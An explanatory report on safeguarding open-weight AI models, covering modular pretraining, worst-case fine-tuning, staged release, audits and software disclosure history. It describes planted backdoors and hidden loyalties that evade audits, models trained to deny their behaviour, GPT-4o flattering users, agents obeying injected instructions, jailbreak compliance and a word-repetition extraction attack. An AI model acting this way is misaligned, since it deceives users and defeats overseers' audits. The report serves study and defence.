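Filtering takes the knowledge away from everyone, including people who develop vaccines. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called GRAM that keeps it available to some users. The company AE Studio developed GRAM in collaboration with Anthropic.

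Before training, the researchers add a small module of extra artificial neurons to every layer of the model for each sensitive subject. They also label the training text by subject. When the model trains on virology text, it uses its general weights and the virology module together to predict the next word. Training then adjusts the virology module every time but the general weights only sometimes (half the time in the main experiment). Most of the virology knowledge therefore builds up in the module, and deleting the module removes it. A developer could publish the weights without the module and keep a complete copy for vetted laboratories. Four modules give 16 possible versions from one training run, while filtering would need a separate run for each version.

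Roland and colleagues score their models by compute ratio. They measure a model's error in predicting text on a subject, then find the point in training at which an ordinary model, trained on everything, had the same error. A ratio of 0.5 means the model predicts the text as well as the ordinary model did halfway through its training. A developer wants a ratio near 1 for the subjects it means to keep and a low ratio for those it means to remove.

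The first test used children's stories sorted by topic and a tiny model of 26 million weights. GRAM averaged 0.95 on topics the researchers kept, against 0.96 for models trained on filtered data. On one topic they removed, stories about deadlines, GRAM scored 0.61 and filtering 0.65. Even filtering can't bring the ratio near zero, probably because much of what a model predicts in any story is ordinary English.

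The second test used a model of 800 million weights and real text on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a little-used programming language. Removing a module again worked about as well as filtering. GRAM did better than filtering when the researchers removed the labels from half the data, as could easily happen with text from the internet. Its ratio on the removed subjects was 0.60, against 0.85 for filtering. A filter misses unlabelled virology text, so the whole model learns from it. In GRAM, a module that already specialises in virology seems to absorb most of the learning from such text.

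Roland and colleagues then compared models of seven sizes, up to five billion weights. The larger the model, the further it fell behind an ordinary model of the same size on the removed subject, and the less an attacker recovered by further training. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* presents this as a sign that attacks get relatively harder and more expensive with scale. But the attack used only about half a million tokens, one six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used. It also stayed the same size while the models and their training data grew, so some of the improvement was to be expected, as Roland and colleagues acknowledge. They expect an attacker with much more text or computing power to recover part of the knowledge. In their post on the work, they add that larger models are still better at the removed subjects than smaller ones.

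The tests of GRAM measured how well the models predict text, not whether they can help with a real task. Nobody knows whether the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant would blur the separation. The largest model tested had about 1/560 as many weights as Kimi K3. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any Claude model and is not sure it ever will.

Some advocates go well beyond this evidence. Judd Rosenblatt of AE Studio, who co-wrote the paper, made GRAM the centre of a proposed national strategy in the Wall Street Journal, according to AE Studio's newsletter. He wants the US to build the world's most capable open-weight model and remove its dangerous abilities before release. Amodei was more careful in his July post for Anthropic. He listed modular training among several methods that may be promising, and left the question of whether they work to the tests he wants before release.

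### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before publishing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI assumed that attackers would modify them and tried to find out how dangerous the result could be. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating a threat and let it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it to solve capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find hidden text. According to Infosecurity Magazine, they aimed to estimate a rough upper bound on the harm adversaries could do.

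The modified model performed worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was itself below "High", the capability level at which OpenAI's safety framework calls for stronger protection. It was slightly better at biology than existing open-weight models. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that on most of the biology tests, some other open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach High in either field, and the company released it.

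This was a better test than asking the released model for dangerous help and counting its refusals. Because the model had web access, the biology result also covered knowledge it could look up. Few attackers can match OpenAI's equipment and expertise, which makes the upper bound more believable. But the bound applies only to the techniques of August 2025, and someone may later find a better way to use the weights.

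According to Casper and colleagues, Wallace and colleagues found one form of data filtering ineffective when they applied it to gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues infer that whether filtering works may depend on the details of the filter, but developers publish too little about their filters for anyone to compare them.

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, criticised OpenAI for measuring against a standard that keeps changing, relying on an internal framework and deciding without external oversight. The last criticism is too strong if it means that no outsider was involved, because OpenAI shared an early draft of the method and first results with several outside reviewers, including METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models. But METR reviewed only the method, not whether OpenAI should release the weights. OpenAI defined High, ran the tests and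 decided what the results meant.

The moving baseline is a problem mainly for the comparison with other open-weight models, because each strong release raises it. The High threshold doesn't change with new releases, although OpenAI can revise it. Özcan and colleagues also note that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks without publishing comparable tests. OpenAI therefore drew criticism for a test that its competitors had not reported doing.

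### What developers do before release

Casper and colleagues checked what developers reported about safeguards for ten of the most downloaded open-weight model families released between January and October 2025. The table combines their count with the methods that they, Concordia AI and Z.AI say are still missing. Developers may have done more than they reported.

| Step before release | What developers reported | What is still missing |
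|---|---|---|
| Filter the training data | Six of ten mentioned it, two of them in no more than three sentences | A reliable way to tell which text leads to which ability |
| Train the model to resist changes | None of ten | A method that holds up when outsiders test it and doesn't damage the model |
| Test a deliberately modified version | Only OpenAI, for gpt-oss | An agreed set of attacks |
| Release in stages | None of ten | Any control after the final stage |
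| Mark the weights so that copies can be traced | None of ten | A mark that survives ordinary modification |

Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026 because the model could be misused. Vetted security partners tested it first. Z.AI then opened wider access and an API, and it published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This let the company look for problems while it could still withhold the weights.

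Concordia AI and Z.AI turn this practice into a general procedure. Developers should estimate the worst that a well-equipped attacker could get out of the model and then place it in one of three zones. They can publish the weights in the green zone, should restrict or stage the release in the yellow zone, and should suspend it in the red zone. Because a publisher can't monitor users or block them later, an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one.

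The procedure doesn't specify how much lower. Developers must make an overall judgment, weighing the model's abilities, its likely users and the setting against society's capacity to absorb harm, so two developers could follow the procedure honestly and reach opposite decisions. Z.AI is also one of the companies whose models it would govern. The complaint about OpenAI's yardstick therefore applies here too, although the framework is more explicit about what a developer should consider.

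### Biology, images and hacking

Safeguards have the best chance of surviving release in biology, because much of the dangerous knowledge is in specialist text that can be filtered out of training data and that most users never need. The protection would be strongest against novices, who may not know which documents to give the model or how to judge its answers, whereas experts can supply the documents themselves. Casper and colleagues suspect that a model ignorant of a subject would also be worse at searching for information about it, as people are, but they know of no test of this on large models. Until someone runs one, filtering is a reason to expect a published model to help novices less, but it doesn't establish that the model is safe.

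Users can already remove safeguards against making sexual images of people without their consent. Offenders who fine-tune a model on pictures of a victim also supply the knowledge it lacked. Casper and colleagues examined image and video generators that people commonly use for deepfakes, and found that only the developers of FLUX and Wan mentioned filtering data for safety. Better filtering could help only with future models.

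Hacking is the hardest case because finding a weakness in a program takes much the same skill as writing or repairing one. Casper and colleagues list separating offensive from defensive cybersecurity as an open problem. GRAM's success with its cybersecurity module doesn't solve it, because the text for that module came from academic papers, while ordinary program code stayed in the general training data. The experiment shows that a model can get worse at predicting papers about security, but not that it can lose the ability to find a bug. Z.AI called its announcement of GLM-5.3 "Frontier Coding with Emergent Cyber Capabilities", which suggests that the model's hacking ability developed alongside its programming ability.

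A developer could presumably make a model worse at hacking by making it worse at programming, but programming is a large part of why people want these models. The premise therefore holds for hacking, and the case for publishing such a model has to rest on what attackers can already use and how quickly defenders can fix their software.

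## The argument that open access brings flaws to light

If a determined user can strip a published model of its safeguards, the case for publishing it depends on the benefits. The benefit most relevant to safety is that outsiders may find flaws the developer missed. The industry letter that Microsoft published in July 2026 relies on this when it warns that closed models can fail without anyone outside noticing. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* lists the same benefit. People who have the weights can look for bugs and biases and compare a developer's claims with what the model does.

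The argument needs five premises:

1. Testing before release misses serious flaws.
2. More testers, and testers of different kinds, find more of them.
3. Inspecting the weights or the training data reveals flaws that using the model does not.
4. Enough of the people who find a flaw report it.
5. The report leads to a repair.

Without the premise about inspection, the argument would support only a public service with many users, who could find the same flaws without downloading the model. The premise about repair raises a separate difficulty, because a correction to a published model has to reach every copy. The other four premises can be tested against cases here.

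Adding testers can raise the chance that someone finds a flaw. Suppose each tester has a 1% chance of finding it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of ten testers finds it is 1 − 0.99<sup>10</sup>, or about 10%. With 300 testers it is 95%. If only half of those who find the flaw would report it, the chance of getting a report from 300 testers falls to 78%. In practice testers often try the same things, so the 300th adds less than this calculation suggests, and a tester with an unusual background may add more than dozens of similar ones. If the testers' level of access doesn't let them see the flaw, adding more of them doesn't help.

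### What ordinary use reveals

Outside testers often have little time before a release. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues note in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. When testers get access only after release, the service's filters can hide what the model can do, and its usage limits can prevent them from running enough tests for a reliable result. Short tests make missed flaws likely, but only an actual case can show that a developer missed a serious one.

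One such case began on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and agreed with them far too readily. Within days, people were posting examples of it praising bad ideas and endorsing harmful decisions. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April. Casper and colleagues' 2026 paper on open-weight models uses the episode to illustrate what a developer can do while it still controls a model.

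OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had done well in automated tests and in a trial with a small share of users, but that some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests the company used to decide on a launch was specifically for flattery, and it went ahead. It traced part of the problem to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which tend to reward agreeable answers.

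The episode supports the claims that testing before release misses flaws and that more people find more of them. It doesn't support publishing weights, because the people who noticed the flaw were using a closed model, and its owner could repair it for everyone at once. It also contradicts a strong reading of the industry letter, since outsiders can detect some failures of closed models. But they couldn't find the cause. OpenAI chose to explain it, and nobody outside the company had the training data or the two versions of the weights needed to check the explanation.

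Flattery is also easy for users to find, because it appears in ordinary conversations. A model that misbehaves only when a prompt contains a rare phrase, or only towards certain people, could serve millions of users without anyone noticing a pattern in the few bad answers.

### What each kind of access adds

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case for deeper inspection. It sorts access by what a tester can see. Black-box access means sending inputs and reading outputs, as any user of a public service can. White-box access is full access to the weights and everything the model computes from them, and grey-box access is anything in between. The paper also describes "outside-the-box" access, which is information about how the developer built and tested the system. Downloadable weights therefore give white-box access,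 but only a release that includes data and code gives much outside-the-box access.

| Access | What the tester gets | What the tester can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Answers to chosen inputs | Run standard tests, write jailbreaks by hand, let a program try many variations |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word | Steer the search for failures by how close the model came to failing |
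| White-box | Weights, internal activity, and the ability to train the model further | Calculate inputs that make the model fail, look for what it represents internally, bring out hidden abilities by fine-tuning |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation, the developer's own test results | Search the data for illegal or planted material, trace a flaw to its cause, test what the developer skipped |

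White-box access helps most in finding failures caused by inputs that nobody would think of trying. A tester with the weights can calculate how a small change in each part of the input would shift the output, and a program can use those calculations to search for an input that makes the model fail. Some of these inputs look like gibberish to people, and a tester limited to queries would have to find them by chance.

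The weights also let a tester examine a model without the filters around it. When a public service declines a request, an outsider often can't tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked it, and so can't tell whether the model would still refuse if the filter failed.

Casper and colleagues also think inspecting a model's internals could give better evidence that a flaw is absent than querying it can. No finite number of queries can show that a model will never fail, because an untried input might still break it. Their example is a model that adjusts its answers to please conservative or liberal users. A black-box tester can only collect conversations in which this doesn't happen, whereas a white-box tester could check whether a classifier can recover the user's political leaning from the model's internal activity. If it can't, the model is unlikely to be tailoring its answers to the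 user's politics. Casper and colleagues acknowledge, however, that methods for reading a model's internals are imperfect.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit and suits AI systems well, because testers can query them repeatedly and see how they would behave in practice. The same tests also work on any model, whatever its internal design. Casper and colleagues also accept that queries are useful, but it remains unclear how much more testers find when they can inspect a model's internals.

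### Attempts to measure the difference

In the ideal experiment, researchers would give some testers a chat window and others the weights, then count the flaws each group found. Nobody knows how many flaws an ordinary model has, so researchers plant known flaws in the models they use for testing.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests or a habit of flattering the user. They trained the models not to admit to the behaviour when asked. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It submitted ten guesses in each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

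The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with only ordinary chat, and in 58.0% with the best tool. That tool used a second AI model to write many varied openings of text, which the model under test continued outside the usual chat format. Tools that read or altered the model's internal activity did less well. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest quarter of the models, but did slightly worse than ordinary chat on models trained more thoroughly not to confess. A tool can lower the success rate by sending the agent after false leads.

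One hidden behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. The agent found it using a tool that made the model write the user's next message, because the model repeatedly invented users who worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different laboratories and noticed the favouritism. With this tool it succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how Sheshadri and colleagues had planted the behaviour. None of the tools for examining the model's internals helped the agent find it.

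This counts against the claim that inspection finds what use cannot. But the most successful tools also needed more than ordinary chat access. They had to make the model continue raw text, write the user's part or begin an answer with words the tester chose. Anyone with the weights can do all of this, while the operator of a closed service decides whether to allow it. The comparison therefore supports flexible access, but it doesn't show that testers must see the weights. It also provides little evidence about expert investigators, because an AI agent chose how to use the tools and often used them badly.

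On the hardest quarter of the models, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The average success rate across tools was 22.2%, even with ten guesses. The models may also have been easier to investigate than real ones, because Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour with brief extra training, which can leave recognisable traces.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, planted a rarer behaviour in three sizes of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 2.5 model. They trained the models to encourage users towards violence or sabotage on behalf of one politician, but only if the user already held extreme views that would benefit that politician. In suitable test conversations the models did this about 70% of the time. Otherwise they behaved like normal assistants.

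Testers who didn't know which politician the model favoured found nothing with any of five black-box methods, even when Lamerton and Roger told them what kind of conversation would activate the behaviour. An automated auditing agent couldn't reliably tell the altered models from unaltered ones either. Most attempts failed even when testers knew the politician's name, though the most successful method exposed the behaviour in 17% of attempts on one of the models. These results are close to the case in the arithmetic where each tester's chance is zero, so recruiting more testers would achieve little.

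The secret was easier to find in the training data. Lamerton and Roger mixed the harmful conversations into ordinary ones and had a language model rate 100 random samples for how worrying they looked. When one conversation in eight was harmful, seven samples received the highest rating, five of them harmful. When the share was one in 32, three samples received the highest rating, one of them harmful. These numbers are small, but one suspicious conversation is enough to start an investigation. A more skilful attacker might write training examples that look innocent. Lamerton and Roger also did not test whether reading the models' internal activity would have revealed the secret.

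Outsiders couldn't run this check on Kimi, GLM or most other open-weight models because only the weights are available, and Sheshadri and colleagues found those hard to exploit.

A much smaller experiment suggests that the methods can complement each other. In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (2026), a language model looked for hidden triggers in three networks with only 433 adjustable numbers each. It found the trigger in one network by reading the weights and in another by sending test requests. Neither method found the third. Nobody can read the weights of a large language model in the same way, so the result shows only that inspection and use can find different flaws.

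### Child abuse images in the LAION-5B dataset

The clearest real example of a discovery that required openness involved training data. In 2022, LAION, a non-profit, published LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion links to images, each with a caption. Stability AI used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion. Thiel, of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research centre on the abuse of online platforms, reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023) that the list included links to many hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse.

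Thiel was not the first to suspect that LAION's dataset contained child sexual abuse images. LAION's leaders had discussed the possibility on their public chat server as early as 2021, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*. Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) reports that developers had pointed out some of the images in online forums from April 2023. According to Fortune (2023), another researcher noticed suspicious keywords in the captions, and Thiel started work in September 2023 after a tip from someone in the field.

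Thiel mainly used PhotoDNA, Microsoft software that converts an image into a digital fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprints of known abuse images. This let him search without looking at the material. He also used classifiers and looked for images similar to those already matched. Child-protection organisations confirmed matches where they could. According to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023), he checked more than 32 million entries, a little over half a percent of the dataset. He found 3,226 suspected cases, and outside parties validated 1,008 of them.

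LAION had filtered the links before publishing them, but the filters had failed. It withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published the report. LAION (2024) reports that it compared the dataset with lists of more than 16 million fingerprints from two child-protection organisations, and with others from Thiel. It removed 2,236 links and published a cleaned version on 30 August 2024.

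Stanford thought its count was probably a significant undercount, while LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound and suspects that many of those links no longer worked. But that upper bound covers only images the organisations already knew about, not those nobody had yet identified. In either case the share of the dataset is minute, so a casual look through the links would not have settled the matter.

Nobody could have made this discovery from the weights of Stable Diffusion alone, because weights don't contain a list of training images to compare with the fingerprints. LAION makes a related point about Llama, Mistral and Gemma, whose developers publish weights without the data. The makers of closed image generators may have collected the same pictures from the same websites, but outsiders can't check, so the flaws found in open datasets aren't evidence that closed ones are cleaner.

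Openness exposed the flaw in the dataset, but publishing the dataset had already done part of the harm by spreading the abuse material. Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full set of images had abuse material unless they took extraordinary measures to prevent it. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* adds that open datasets are hard to clean because no central authority holds the images.

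The case also weakens the premise that people report what they find. Developers had been discussing some of the images openly for eight months before LAION withdrew the dataset. LAION complains that it heard about the report from Bloomberg only a day before publication, although Stanford had known about the problem for weeks or months. The months of delay came largely from the time it took to tell someone who could act on the flaw, rather than the time it took to find it.

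### Training data extracted from ChatGPT

Openness can also help researchers find flaws in closed models. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) studied how much text models memorise and whether an outsider can make them repeat it. This matters for privacy because training data taken from the web includes names, addresses and phone numbers.

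They began with open models such as Pythia, whose developers had published the training data as well as the weights. To identify memorised outputs, they gave a model short pieces of text and searched the training data for exact matches to what it wrote next. Without the data, they might have mistaken copied passages for original ones, or the reverse.

The same prompts worked badly on ChatGPT, because OpenAI had trained it to answer like an assistant rather than continue a passage. Nasr and colleagues got around this by asking it to repeat a word such as "poem" forever. After many repetitions, the model sometimes drifted into unrelated text, some of it copied word for word from its training data, including people's contact details. They extracted more than 10,000 distinct memorised passages with about $200 worth of queries.

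OpenAI's training data was secret, so the researchers checked the passages against roughly nine terabytes of text from public datasets. A long exact match with text that was online before the model existed is strong evidence of copying. The method misses memorised text that isn't in those datasets, so their count was a lower limit.

The researchers discovered the attack in July 2023, told OpenAI on 30 August and published on 28 November, 90 days later. This is the kind of reporting that the discovery argument relies on. But the flaw was in a closed model, and they triggered it with queries that any customer could have sent. They used open models to develop and check their methods. This required only that some models be open along with their data, not that ChatGPT be open.

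The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* counts research of this kind among the benefits of open release, because some work on a model's internals is impossible through an ordinary API. It is less certain how much of this research requires the newest models to be open. A smaller or older model may show how memorisation works, but it can't reveal flaws that appear only in stronger ones. Casper and colleagues say in their 2026 paper that the release of DeepSeek R1 enabled independent safety research on a model close to the most capable of its time.

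### Outside tests of DeepSeek's models

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and outsiders soon tested it without needing DeepSeek's cooperation. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models. CAISI reported that AI agents built on R1-0528, an updated version of R1, were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on leading US models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they processed. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models tested.

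These tests measured answers to prompts, so a tester could in principle have run them through DeepSeek's own service. But because testers held the weights, DeepSeek could not refuse them access, change the model halfway through or see what they were testing. Charnock and colleagues also value stable access to one version, because other teams can repeat a test only if the model stays the same.

The security company CrowdStrike used the weights more directly. In November 2025 it reported that R1 wrote less secure code when a request mentioned subjects that the Chinese government considers politically sensitive. Without such mentions, the model produced code with serious vulnerabilities in 19% of cases. The share rose to 27.2% when CrowdStrike said that the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet, although the location was irrelevant to the task.

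CrowdStrike ran a downloaded copy of DeepSeek's R1, without the filters that surround DeepSeek's hosted service. R1 planned an answer to a request that mentioned the banned religious movement Falun Gong, then refused to give it. Because no filters were in place, the refusal came from the model itself. A customer of the hosted service could not have told whether the model or a filter was responsible.

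Even so, outsiders couldn't tell from the weights why the code got worse, just as they could describe GPT-4o's behaviour but not trace its cause. CrowdStrike thought that DeepSeek had probably not trained the model to write insecure code on purpose, and suggested that the insecure code was a side effect of training the model to follow the official political line. Testing this explanation would require the training data or an expensive attempt to reproduce the training.

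Both testers had interests of their own. CAISI belongs to a government that competes with China over AI, and CrowdStrike sells security. A sceptic who has the hardware can rerun the experiments on a published model, but only if the testers also publish their prompts and scoring methods. With a closed model, readers often have to take the report on trust.

### Objections to the argument

Critics of open release can draw their simplest objection from the GPT-4o episode. Millions of customers tested a closed model by using it, so a developer can have many testers without releasing the weights. Supporters can answer that customers find flaws that show up in ordinary use but are much worse at finding rare triggers or illegal training data. The planted-flaw experiments only partly support this answer, because looking inside the models helped less than supporters would expect and the best evidence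 was often in the data.

Testers can inspect a model deeply without its weights being published. Casper and colleagues (2024) describe "de facto white-box access", in which a tester can run almost any procedure on the weights while they stay on the developer's machines. Supporters of open release reply that the developer would still choose the testers, the time and the conditions. Publishing the weights removes that choice, so critics whom the developer would never invite can also inspect the model. This argument is stronger than the claim that only open weights allow thorough testing.

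Another objection is that few people inspect what is released, and an open model can go unexamined for years. Most of the thousands of modified models on Hugging Face have probably never had an independent audit. Serious inspection takes expertise and, for the largest models, dozens of expensive chips. LAION-5B was a famous dataset, and the fingerprinting software already existed, yet more than a year passed before anyone searched it systematically.

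The objection is weaker for popular models, which tend to get more attention. Casper and colleagues put downloads of gpt-oss-120b at more than three million a month, and a flaw in such a model matters far more than a flaw in one with a dozen users. One competent person may also be enough to find a flaw. But an audit of the original model doesn't cover flaws that fine-tuning later introduces in a version nobody has checked.

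Attackers can also use what they learn from open models against closed ones. For example, researchers developed attacks on an open model that then worked on GPT-4 and Claude 2.

The benefit of discovery, like the risk of misuse, should therefore be measured against a closed alternative. The measure is how many more serious flaws people find and report because a model's weights are public, compared with a closed model with many users and deep access for selected researchers. The experiments with planted behaviours come closest to measuring this, but the researchers put the flaws there themselves and the testers had strong reasons to report them. LAION-5B is the only one of the four cases in which the discovery clearly depended on publication, and it is a dataset rather than a model.

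## How software security came to disclose vulnerabilities, and what the evidence shows

The argument that outsiders find flaws that a maker misses comes from software, where people have debated it for decades and collected some data. They often merge the question of whether a program's source code (the text that programmers write) should be public with the question of whether someone who discovers a vulnerability should publish it. The answers can differ for the same product. Microsoft keeps the source code of Windows private but each month announces the vulnerabilities it has fixed. Linux developers publish their source code but discuss newly reported vulnerabilities on a private mailing list.

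### From secrecy to coordinated disclosure

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs advised the designers of military ciphers to assume that the enemy knows how the cipher works. Only the key, a piece of information that the users can change, should have to stay secret. If the enemy learns the key, choosing another takes far less time than replacing the whole cipher system. Designers can follow Kerckhoffs's principle without publishing a design, as long as the cipher's security doesn't depend on keeping the design secret.

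Secrecy can still delay attacks. Anderson's *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* gives the example of the processors that banks use to protect cash machine PINs. These processors were flawed all along, but for years few people outside the payment industry took any notice of them. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective.

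Companies have also tried to keep known flaws secret. In February 2003 Citibank obtained an injunction against reporting flaws in cash machine systems that Anderson and two colleagues had disclosed as expert witnesses at a trial. The researchers had published their attacks in the days before the hearing, and people downloaded the technical report more than 110,000 times.

Full disclosure is the opposite policy: the finder publishes every detail at once, whether or not a fix exists. This warns users and embarrasses slow companies, but it also tells attackers about the flaw before anyone can repair it. Coordinated disclosure is a compromise between the two. The finder tells the maker first and publishes after a fix or a deadline. Google Project Zero (2019), a team that searches widely used software for unknown vulnerabilities, last revised its rules in July 2025. They have four steps:

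1. **Report.** The team sends the maker a detailed private description. Within about a week it also announces that it has reported a flaw in the product, without technical details.
2. **Deadline.** The maker has 90 days, or seven if attackers are already using the flaw. The team may add 14 days if the maker commits to releasing a fix within them.
3. **Fix.** The maker writes a patch, tests it and makes it available to users.
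4. **Publication.** If the patch comes within 90 days, the team publishes the details 30 days later, which gives users time to install it. If the patch comes in the extra 14 days, publication follows by day 120 at the latest. Otherwise the team publishes on day 90, even though users have no fix.

Google Project Zero uses the term "coordinated vulnerability disclosure" only for an older practice in which the software's maker chose the disclosure date. Its researchers had followed that practice for over a decade, and many fixes took more than six months, while some never came. In February 2015, the team introduced a 14-day extension to its 90-day deadline. Of the 1,927 vulnerabilities it counts since then, makers fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 within the extension. The team published the other 60 without a fix. It argues that publishing an unfixed flaw rarely helps attackers, because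 a report usually describes only one of several flaws they would need to combine.

Many software makers also pay outsiders who report vulnerabilities. These payments, called bug bounties, encourage people to look for flaws and report them to the maker rather than sell them to someone who would exploit them.

### Anderson's equivalence argument

Open source code makes flaws easier to find, which helps both attackers and defenders. Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, proved in 2002 that under ideal conditions the two effects cancel out.

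His proof starts from the observation that testers find the obvious bugs first, so each further hour turns up fewer. After t hours of testing and repair, the chance that the next hour exposes a flaw in a large system is roughly K/t, where K depends on the initial quality of the code, so doubling the testing time halves the chance.

Suppose that hiding the source code makes every flaw λ times harder to find. If this slowed only the attacker, the chance of finding a flaw in an hour would fall from K/t to K/(λt), where t is the number of hours the defenders have spent testing and K is a constant. But if the defenders also worked without the source code, their t hours of testing would remove only as many flaws as t/λ hours with it. The attacker's chance would then be K/(λ × t/λ) = K/t, the same as before. If λ is 5, for example, 10,000 hours of testing without the source code remove as many flaws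 as 2,000 hours with it. More flaws remain in the program, but the attacker takes five times as long to find each one.

Anderson argued that a company could not escape this by giving the source code only to its own testers, because a large commercial product has dozens of paid testers and perhaps tens of thousands of outsiders who try it before its official launch. Even if the source code made the paid testers 100 times as effective, the outsiders would soon contribute more testing in total.

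The cancellation depends on several assumptions, and Anderson discussed how most of them fail in practice:

| Assumption | What breaks it | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| The program has enough flaws for averages to hold | A small program may have only a few | Either side |
| Flaws are independent of one another | A new technique can expose many flaws of the same kind, as happened with stack overflows, a common memory error | Attackers at first, then defenders who build tools against that kind of flaw |
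| People search at random | Source code shows which parts are new, and new code has the most bugs. Attackers can also concentrate on dull parts that volunteers neglect | Attackers of open code |
| Makers fix flaws at once | IBM fixed mainframe bugs the eighth time users reported them. One maker spent its whole notice period arguing about which department was to blame | Attackers |
| Source code speeds up both sides equally | Hostile testers find more than evaluators whom the maker pays, but users of open programs may report problems more effectively | Either side |
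| Open and closed programs start out equally good | Programmers who expect readers may write more carefully, while commercial deadlines encourage haste | Defenders of open code |
| The program has had time to settle | After someone publishes a new kind of attack, it is quicker to check whether it works on open code | Attackers of open code, for a while |

Anderson also described an advantage that attackers have whether the code is open or closed. If a program has a million flaws, each of which takes a billion hours on average to find, an attacker looking for any flaw will find one in about 1,000 hours. A defender who works for a million hours will remove about 1,000 flaws, and so has about a 0.1% chance of having removed the one the attacker found.

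The theorem therefore doesn't show that open and closed programs are equally secure in practice. That depends on whether its assumptions hold, and Anderson called for data on which failures matter most.

### Whether finding vulnerabilities makes software safer

In 2004, Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* questioned the value of publishing vulnerabilities even when a fix comes out the same day. Many users install fixes months late, and attackers learn from the announcement what to look for.

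He imagined a researcher who is the first person to discover a flaw. If the researcher reports it, the maker publishes a fix and attackers go after everyone who has not installed it. Call the cost of those attacks C<sub>pub</sub>. If the researcher stays silent, there is no cost unless an attacker finds the same flaw. That attacker would use it secretly for a time, at a cost of C<sub>priv</sub>, until somebody noticed and the maker published a fix. The public attacks would then follow as well. If p is the probability that an attacker finds the flaw, reporting reduces the expected cost only when

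p × (C<sub>priv</sub> + C<sub>pub</sub>) > C<sub>pub</sub>

If the public attacks would cost $10 million and the secret attacks $2.5 million, reporting is better only when p is above 80%. If the secret attacks would instead cost $40 million, reporting is better when p is above 20%. The choice therefore depends heavily on the rediscovery rate, which is how often a second person independently finds a flaw. Publishing a flaw that nobody else would ever have found causes attacks that would not have happened, but staying silent about one that an attacker was about to find only prolongs the danger.

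Rescorla had no direct measure of p, so he estimated it from how quickly the supply of flaws was running out. If a program has a limited number of flaws and people keep removing them, new discoveries should become rarer, and anyone still searching is fairly likely to find a given flaw. If discoveries continue at a steady rate, the supply is effectively endless and p is close to zero.

He took his data from ICAT, a US government index of vulnerabilities. He fitted two trend lines to the discoveries for each of four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0, and found no significant decline. When he grouped vulnerabilities by the year they entered the software, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline in discoveries. His estimate most favourable to disclosure used the whole dataset, despite its known biases, and gave vulnerabilities a half-life of roughly two and a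 half to three and a half years.

Rescorla argued that even if attackers would eventually find every flaw, later harm is preferable to the same harm now. If society discounts future harm by 3% a year, the expected harm from waiting is 89% of the harm from an immediate discovery by attackers. Reporting the flaw now would then be worthwhile only if discovery by an attacker does at least 12% more damage than discovery by a researcher. At a discount rate of 12% a year, an attacker's discovery would have to do about 52% more damage. Rescorla thought both unlikely, because attacks tend to alert administrators and most of the damage comes after publication.

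In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter tested the claim that the discovery of vulnerabilities doesn't slow down. They chose OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long given priority to security, and used its code history to find when each vulnerability entered the program and when it was fixed. People reported 140 vulnerabilities over seven and a half years and 15 versions, from 1998 to 2005, and 87 of them were already in the first version studied.

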